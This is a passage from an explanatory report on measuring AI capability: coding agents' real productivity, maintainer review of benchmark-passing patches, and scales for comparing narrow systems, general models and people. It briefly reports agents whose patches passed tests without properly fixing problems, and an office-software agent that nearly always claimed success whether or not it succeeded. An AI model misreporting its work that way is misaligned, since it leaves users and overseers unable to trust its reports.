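Timing the work had also become harder, since people often did other things while an agent ran. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR believes AI tools were probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

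### More code than finished software

Company records cover far more people than these trials do. They usually count pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of a project when someone merges them.

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimate that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from those.

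The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so the estimate relies on comparing those who did with colleagues who did not. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a date before the rollout and found no significant difference. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that counting pull requests rewards people who make many small ones.

Randomised trials of an earlier generation of assistants had similar results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI increased completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least where people knew the code best.

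Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to examine whether the extra code led to more finished software. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks, meaning those whose code had gone into use, rose only slightly. The rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Chen and Stratton estimate that the tasks did not become larger either. The bottleneck was code review, in which one engineer checks another's changes. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

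Demirer, Musolff and Yang found bigger gains but the same pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. If the rest of the work on each project takes as long as before, the most that faster coding can do is:

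highest possible output, compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent coding)

In the survey of Microsoft developers, coding and debugging took about a fifth of the week. An agent that did both perfectly and instantly would raise output by at most 25%. If coding and debugging took half the week, as in the smaller field study, output could at most double. Any extra time spent reviewing would reduce these gains.

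### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes go into it. They care whether a change works and whether others will be able to read and modify the code later. METR had four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

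The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47 at the time. To allow for this kind of disagreement, which MYCIN's graders also showed, METR divided the models' scores by the human one:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted AI patch ÷ 0.68

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 50 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept 17 of those patches. Its adjusted score is 17% ÷ 0.68 = 25%, half of its test score. In the actual results, adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

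Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. GPT-5 did much worse than the Claude models on code quality, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in that area.

The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The model in the example could have an adjusted score between 21% and 31%. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do.

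Acceptance rates in real projects look much better, but agents' code is often accepted with little scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests, mostly by Claude Code users, and found that the person who opened the request had also merged it in 95% of them.

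Rejections can be just as uninformative about code quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Some did not fix the underlying problem, but maintainers closed others because the requests "looked AI" or because the maintainers objected to AI-written code on principle. In most cases they gave no reason. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human-written one that had passed the same automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). METR's blind review avoids this bias, so it is better evidence about the code itself.

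### The share of code that AI writes

Technology companies often cite how much of their code AI produces. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and that engineers approve it. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the figure at 20% to 30% for some projects. Stripe, a payments company, merges over 1,300 pull requests each week in which agents wrote all of the code.

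These figures show that companies rely heavily on AI to write code. They are poor evidence that the AI is an expert, because engineers may have chosen the task, planned the solution and corrected several bad attempts before the AI's code was added to the codebase.

The share also rises if AI is wordier than people. Kwa (2026) estimates from METR's first trial that programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central figure of 1.83. If AI and people each wrote half of a program's functions, and AI used 1.83 times as many lines, its share of the code would be:

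1.83 ÷ (1.83 + 1) = 65%

Anthropic reports a related figure, that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this means for the value of their research. The simplest version assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI does not help with the rest:

increase in research output = (increase in code)^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8

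If wordiness accounts for a factor of 1.83, useful code rose only 4.4-fold and research output about 2.1-fold. Researchers may also be writing low-value code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Under any of these assumptions, research output rises far less than the amount of code.

### What the tests leave out

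A benchmark usually gives an agent a written task and scores the result soon afterwards. A senior engineer also decides what to build, clarifies requirements with other people, reviews colleagues' work, maintains code for years and is accountable when it fails.

The evidence on deciding what to build mostly concerns what people are willing to delegate. Hua cites a December 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. Kwa quotes Anthropic's own assessment from April 2026 that AI had sped up "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Results on METR's judgement tasks and Cognition's finding that models struggle to work out what users intend are consistent with this assessment.

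Settling requirements is hard to test with old bug reports. OpenAI notes that these reports were often part of a long exchange between a project's maintainers and contributors, which a benchmark cuts short. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that most benchmarks reward confident answers and seldom test whether a system asks a question when it is unsure. They want more tests of people and AI working together. Without such tests, high scores are not evidence that agents are good at settling requirements, though they may still be.

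Agents already do a lot of code review. In popular projects, 59% of the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review were reviewed only by other agents. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the reviews. Agents had evidently not removed the review bottleneck at Chen and Stratton's firms by March 2026.

In maintenance work, agents do best on small jobs. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that makes minor repairs, mostly to code that breaks style rules. Over three months, one team accepted 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests, 28 of them without further changes. Four of the seven rejected requests were duplicates. Because a person had to review every request, this acceptance rate is better evidence than most merge rates. Larger clean-ups are less reliable. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged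 73.5% of agents' refactoring changes, but that many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from automatic code checkers, often while removing old ones.

Neither result shows how easy agent-written code will be to maintain in five years, and today's agents are too new for anyone to know. Some early signs are worrying. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual productivity.

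A more capable agent would cause fewer failures, but a person would still have to answer for them, because responsibility is not a skill. When a release goes wrong, a company needs someone who can explain the decision, fix the problem and accept the consequences. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change if they were still unsure about it, and that they wanted a clear statement of who owned it.

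### How much still applies to late-2026 models

METR's first trial used models that are now very old, so the 19% slowdown it found is very weak evidence about today's tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was under an hour, while the best agents can now finish tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. METR asked the programmers in the trial to keep their tasks to two hours or less, and a current agent could probably do many of those with little help.

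METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids METR's earlier recruitment problem by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had only one task, but it suggests that better models can make skilled people much faster.

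Hua's results on everyday work are less encouraging. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found no significant rise in the share merged among developers who moved to newer Claude models during 2026. The number merged per week rose by 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

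Developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests around the time of the model upgrades, so even a perfect model could have raised that share by only 5.5 points. The share merged also doesn't measure how long the work took. The weekly count has no upper limit, but its interval doesn't rule out a gain of up to 10%.

Hua's explanation is that people mostly give agents work that the older models could already do, which would make the two results compatible. On METR's task, a more capable model could keep improving the result, because a program can nearly always be made a little faster. A better model may therefore help most with work that people have not yet learned to delegate.

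It is less clear how much programmers' skill with the tools matters. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, and programmers who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Programmers have since had much more practice, but the tools have also improved, so either or both could explain the change between METR's two trials.

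The doubts about code quality have probably weakened but not disappeared. METR's maintainers saw no code from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models were already getting better at code quality then. But even the best late-2026 model scored below 50% on Cognition's stricter test of whether code is fit to merge. The evidence of a review bottleneck is fairly recent, though it predates Fable 5. Faster coding would make that bottleneck worse unless reviewing speeds up too.

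Judgement is still the clearest weakness of coding agents. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In November, no model met the standard Epoch AI has for its own employees.

AI companies have the best data on this question, but outsiders can see little of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

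## Why is a narrow system hard to place on a scale of general ability?

"Levels of AGI" gives AlphaFold its highest rating for a narrow system and gives the ChatGPT of 2023 its lowest rating for a general AI system. The ratings are in separate columns, with no rule for converting one into the other. Putting both systems on one scale of general ability is difficult for several reasons. AlphaFold does very few tasks, almost nobody does its main task without a computer, and different scales compare systems with different groups of people. With coding agents, it is also unclear where the system ends and its tools begin.

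### Too few tasks

A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. If the list had 100 tasks, a system would have to meet the threshold on at least 51. AlphaFold would meet it on only one, even if its predictions became perfect.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AGI level as a "floor" of ability, with stronger abilities rising above it as spikes. Taken literally, this is stricter than the "most tasks" rule. AlphaFold fails both standards, but a system that was excellent at 90 of 100 tasks and hopeless at the other ten would pass the "most tasks" rule and still have a very low floor.

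The result also depends on who writes the list. Morris and colleagues suggest that it could contain cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the ways people use AI models. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have about ten to twenty main categories, none of which is protein structure prediction. Lists of practical skills can be far longer. The European Commission's ESCO database has about 14,000 skills, of which AlphaFold could cover a handful at most.

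Sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" is crude, since it puts a chess program and a self-driving car in the same category. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, treats generality as a matter of degree, with five grades plus a zero for systems that can do nothing.

| Grade | What the system can do | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
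| G.2: Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in different domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5: Fully general | The full range of human cognitive tasks | None |

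Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade AlphaFold on their generality scale, but the 2020 version, which predicted the structures of single proteins, fits G.1. AlphaFold 3 also handles RNA, drug-like molecules and complexes, so it seems to fit G.2, but that grade requires mastery and most of its RNA predictions in CASP16 were poor. Because the grades combine breadth with skill, a system that attempts many tasks and does them badly has no obvious grade. The upper grades are also coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools share one, although Claude could carry out much longer sequences of actions.

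Still, the grades improve on two columns because they let someone describe AlphaFold as very skilled but not at all broad, without treating its lack of breadth as a lack of skill. Aguilera Briones praises "Levels of AGI" for making generality an explicit dimension, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. Finer grades of generality do not supply that detail, nor do they settle how much breadth is worth compared with skill, which anyone who wants a single number has to decide. Statistical capability scales combine results into one number, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrower models may score low on its index "despite being very capable within their domain".

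### No human scores to compare with

A scale that covers many tasks needs a common unit, because a mathematics mark and a protein score cannot be averaged directly. Morris and colleagues use the spread of human scores as that unit:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They then cap the result, for example at −3 and 3, so that one extreme score cannot outweigh the rest. Unlike CASP's z-scores, which compare entrants with one another, these z-scores compare a model with people.

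Their worked example has two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% |
| z-score | 1.99 | −1.02 |

The model is about two standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and one below it in puzzles. This kind of unevenness, compared with the usual human pattern, is called jaggedness. Morris and colleagues measure it with an index, J, which is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

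J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

The two z-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from that average, so J is 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a J of 0.91. It improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so its profile became smoother.

The two z-scores compare the model with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics average as that of human experts, although the contest is for school students who did well in an earlier round. They describe the puzzle average simply as human. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test instead and averaged 1 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the model's z-score would be 8.1, capped at 3. J would then rise to 2.01, and the same model would look a third more jagged.

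Even a perfect system would not look perfectly smooth. Its z-scores would be 2.50 on the mathematics test and 1.57 on the puzzles, giving a J of 0.47, because how close people come to full marks differs between the tests. Morris and colleagues present their figures only as an illustration of the method. Using more tests, with matched human groups, would reduce some of these effects.

For AlphaFold the difficulty is more basic, because no human average or spread exists for unaided structure prediction. Results from Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, give some indication of how unaided attempts would score. They tested several systems on 60 structures from CASP16, using the 0-to-1 TM-score. A random walk, which places each point of the chain without regard to the protein, averaged 0.14. ESMFold, a specialist structure predictor, averaged 0.75. The chat model GPT-6.1 Sol, which had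 to write out the coordinates without tools, averaged 0.22.

Suppose that unaided people averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02:

ESMFold: (0.75 − 0.15) ÷ 0.02 = 30, capped at 3

GPT-6.1 Sol: (0.22 − 0.15) ÷ 0.02 = 3.5, capped at 3

Both get the maximum score, although one usually finds the right overall fold and the other does little better than a random walk. Removing the cap would separate them, but the gap would then depend on the tiny standard deviation of people's scores. If that were 0.01 instead of 0.02, ESMFold's z-score would double to 60.

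Morris and colleagues recognise that tasks people cannot do may produce infinite scores. Their suggestions include tying the cap to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile, and replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the middle one, which a few extreme scores hardly affect. Neither method can recover differences in human skill that don't exist. If more than half the people get the same score, such as zero, the median absolute deviation is zero and dividing by it is impossible.

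### Why a one-task system looks perfectly smooth

The jaggedness index has a further problem with narrow systems. If a system does only one task, its average z-score is the same as its only z-score:

J = √((z − z)²) = 0

Morris and colleagues describe a score of 0 as perfectly "smooth", whether the model is better or worse than people. If testers scored only protein predictions, AlphaFold would therefore count as perfectly smooth, and so would a program whose predictions were always wrong.

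Testers could add tasks that AlphaFold cannot do and give it the lowest possible score on them. If it scored 3 on protein prediction and −3 on everything else, the index would be:

| Number of tasks | J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.6 |

The index jumps to its maximum when the second task is added, then falls as the list grows. With 100 tasks, AlphaFold looks much smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with two, because it does equally badly on nearly all of them. Its average z-score would be −2.94, so a reader who saw both numbers would not mistake it for a well-rounded system. But the reader could not tell from either number that AlphaFold is very good at anything.

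This is not a serious fault in an index meant to compare general models on a fixed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues also recommend looking at the full profile, which would show AlphaFold's one high score.

### The reference population changes

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's other recent proposal for measuring general ability, divides human thinking into ten faculties rather than using a single number. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

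For each faculty, testers would give the same range of unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults, then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on each of them.

The paper shows such profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. When DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where tests were most lacking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists these as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

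Even with a complete set of tests, AlphaFold would have no score on most faculties. It takes in sequences of molecules and returns structures, so it cannot follow the instructions for a test of attention or interpret a social situation. It might earn some credit for problem solving, which the framework defines as finding solutions to problems in a particular domain, but predicting structures would be a small part of that score. Testers would have to leave the other faculties blank, which would make the profile incomplete, or enter zeros, which would treat tests that AlphaFold could not take as tests it had failed.

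Adding a protein test would not help much, because of who is in the sample. Suppose one adult in 10,000 specialises in predicting protein structures. In a representative sample of 1,000 people:

chance of including at least one specialist = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Testers would need a sample of about 30,000 adults for a 95% chance of including a specialist in protein structure prediction. In most samples, any working structure predictor would outscore everyone, so AlphaFold 3 would rank level with far less accurate programs. Among the entrants to CASP16, AlphaFold 3 was at the 88th percentile for single proteins. Both percentiles would be correct, because the first compares it with people in general and the second with specialists using software.

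Results from Google DeepMind's two schemes should not be combined, because "Levels of AGI" compares systems with skilled adults, while the newer framework compares them with adults in general. The newer framework also acknowledges that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. That claim is too strong for a single task, since a percentile within a named group is well defined even if another group would give a different one. It is harder to answer the paper's second argument, that people are not general in any formal sense either, because their abilities are adapted to the tasks their surroundings and culture present. A scale built from human faculties therefore measures the abilities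 people happen to have, which do not include predicting how proteins fold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* faces a similar problem with lidar, which some machines use to sense distance with laser light, and leaves abilities that people lack to later versions.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness?

Coding agents are hard to place for a different reason. They can attempt most of the tasks on a general list, but each combines a language model with a harness, and it is not obvious which of the two to rate. The word "agent" does not resolve this, because people use it both for systems that merely call tools and for systems that adapt their behaviour over time (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*).

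In their January 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues measure the model alone and compare it with people who have no tools, though they say measuring the whole system could also be useful. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published two months later with several of the same authors, recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and a model tested alone may perform very differently from the product people use.

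The framework acknowledges a drawback to that choice. A model's measured intelligence would depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system must answer unaided, but only the ability to search if it can look the answer up. Giving people the same tools as the system, as the framework requires, does not remove this problem.

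How much this matters for coding agents depends on how much the harness adds. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance. Switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every harness, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 to 15.

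On a larger set of tasks, however, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the hardest tasks, and no harness was consistently best.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a much larger effect when the model had little working space. The experiment tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks and limited it to 20,480 tokens (word fragments) of text at a time. One version of the harness kept the entire history in view and stopped when the space was full. The other shortened old results and intervened when the model kept repeating itself. The second version solved 72 tasks, compared with 43 for the first. With nearly 13 times as much space, the two versions did about equally well. Lewis concludes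 that testers should test the model and harness as a unit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The figure for models would be higher if one of them were much weaker than the others. But together with Liu and Han's results, the comparison suggests that a capable model's coding score mostly reflects the model when limits are loose. Under tighter limits, the harness accounts for more of the score. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) therefore asks leaderboards to require the harness version along with the model's name, which would at least show readers which model and harness produced a score.

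### Is a coding agent narrow?

If the model accounts for most of a coding agent's score, the agent is hardly narrow in the way AlphaFold is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a much older system of a similar kind, at G.3. People also use coding agents for work that has little to do with software development. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, give tax returns, writing and personal notes as examples, and report that Anthropic renamed its developer kit for Claude Code the "Agent SDK". They argue that office work takes place almost entirely in software, so an agent that can write and run programs can reach most of it.

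To test this, Ivanov and colleagues set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. They gave an agent written instructions, company rules and a single tool for running commands. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier. Its scores fell sharply as they added decisions and constraints. When told to buy only from American suppliers, it looked for words such as "American" in the suppliers' names instead of checking their addresses. It nearly always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

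Those models date from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents. Their early successes are more informative because they show that the agents already had some ability outside software development. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) provides further evidence. Two coding agents tried to reproduce results from 54 papers using the original data and code. Claude Code gave an answer for every task and repaired old analysis programs without help, while OpenAI's Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks. Both correctly identified all ten cases in which the materials were insufficient.

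Results were weaker in *Mind the Gap* (2026), an exam in using office software. Codex scored 68.8% and Claude Code 53.0%, compared with a community reference score of 95.5%. Their programs nearly always ran successfully, but the agents lost marks on details such as exact colours, style names and chart layouts. They could attempt the work, but not at the level claimed for their coding.

A coding agent is therefore better described as a general system with an unusually strong record in one field. The tests that support the claim of expertise cover mainly software. To rate the agent's general ability, testers would also need to measure it on most other cognitive tasks, because a high coding score does not show how well it performs on them.

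### When the agent calls AlphaFold

The boundary matters even more when an agent can use a specialist program. Many new AI products for scientists have the same basic design as coding agents. According to *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom* (Buntz, 2026), such an agent could call AlphaFold 3 through its harness to predict a protein complex. The agent would then have access to AlphaFold's skill at this task without having that skill itself.

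General models have very little protein-folding ability of their own. Without tools, the highest average score among four leading chat models on Liu and colleagues' three sets of proteins was 0.22, by GPT-6.1 Sol. If one of these models could run ESMFold, it could match ESMFold's score just by passing on the sequence. A general scale that credited the model with that score would be measuring a specialist program that someone else had built.

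An agent can also do part of the work itself. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes a language model that writes programs to select and rearrange the related sequences AlphaFold 3 uses as evidence. AlphaFold 3 makes a prediction from each version. The agent studies the confidence scores and predicted structures, tries again, and then chooses one version without seeing the measured structure. Some of the leading human teams in CASP16 improved AlphaFold's results in much the same way, by giving it better input.

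In such cases, testers can separate the two contributions by running AlphaFold 3 with its default input as well:

agent's contribution = score with the agent − score with the default input

If AlphaFold 3 alone scored 0.53 on DockQ, the 0-to-1 measure for complexes, and the agent and AlphaFold 3 together scored 0.58, the agent would have added 0.05. The agent could also add nothing, because it may nominate the default prediction, or make the result worse by choosing badly. People using AlphaFold can be compared with AlphaFold alone in the same way. If everyone in the human baseline could use AlphaFold, as the rule about equal tools requires, the test would show who is best at using it, which is a different skill from predicting a structure.

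It is harder to subtract one part's contribution to a system's performance when the parts are trained together. Liu and colleagues built Calpha by joining a general language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to a pretrained program that generates protein structures. When a user asks for a structure in ordinary English, the language model either replies in text or passes its internal representation of the protein to the structure program. To the user, the system looks like one general model that can fold proteins.

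The folding ability still seems to come mostly from the specialist parts. In an early experiment, before Qwen had any training on proteins, its general knowledge added practically nothing. A small version of the structure program scored 0.346 when given only the letters of the protein sequence and 0.347 when given Qwen's representation of them. The finished system scored 0.635 on parts of proteins from CASP16. A similar system without the language model in the middle scored 0.682, though differences in training may explain some of that gap.

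Training on proteins also lowered the language model's accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. Calpha covers more kinds of task than Qwen, but it would score lower on a scale based on those questions.

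## Can people, narrow tools and general models share one numerical scale?

Language models seldom all have scores on the same benchmarks, because developers stop using a benchmark once the best models score near 100%, and older models often have no results on its replacement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models despite these gaps by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has used it to place groups of people on the same scale as models.

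### How the scale links different tests

Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. The expected score is 50% when the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a slope parameter sets how steep the curve is.

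Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above both:

WeirdML: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

A model's ability has to increase by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to rise from 20% to 80%, but by only 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models of similar ability, but over a narrower range.

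A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Models that took more than one test make up for the gaps, because their scores show how the tests compare in difficulty. Suppose two tests, X and Y, both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, so Y is one unit harder than X. Model B takes only Y and scores 73%, so its ability is one unit above Y's difficulty and two units above A's ability. Its expected score on X is therefore 88%.

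The formula depends only on differences, so the units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Index scores also predict how long a task AI models can complete, which is measured outside the benchmarks that produced the scores. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's 50% time horizon. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Globaia, which is 24 points above GPT-5. That gap equals 4.8 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 64 hours. On METR's longer tasks, the best models have a horizon of about a working week. The two figures are within a factor of two, although they are for different models.

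### People as test-takers

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores and entered each group of people as if it were a model. The results are in the lab's own units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.81.

| Group | Ability | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | General knowledge (MMLU) 34.5%; school science (ScienceQA) 88.4% |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%; primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) 96.8%; contest mathematics (MATH level 5) 40%; computer use (OSWorld) 72.4% |
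| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%; MMLU 89.8% |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%; finance (PRBench) 79.6% |
| Top performers | 4.53 | MATH level 5 90%; locating photographs (GeoBench) 90% |

Skilled generalists, who are educated people working outside their own field, score just below Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. Domain experts score level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab estimates that the best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025.

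The order of the groups is plausible, but very little evidence supports the distances between them. Domain experts have two measured scores, both on GPQA Diamond, and their MMLU score is an estimate by that benchmark's developers. The committees' finance figure is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. Their FrontierMath figure pools the results of eight competing teams. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. If it overestimates the difficulty of FrontierMath, the committees' rating is too high.

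The top performers' two scores come from one leading GeoBench player and one mathematician, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. High scores are also a poor basis for estimating ability, because the curve relating ability to score is nearly flat near the top. With a slope of 1, someone who scores 90% is 2.2 units above the test's difficulty, and someone who scores 95% is 2.9 units above it. That 0.7-unit gap is about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the paper's scale.

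One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, so models cannot have surpassed them in any general sense. The lab replied that its results cover closed questions under time limits, on which leading models outscored the experts who took the tests. Both are right, but "Domain Expert" is a misleading name for a level based mostly on GPQA Diamond.

### The eight benchmarks left out

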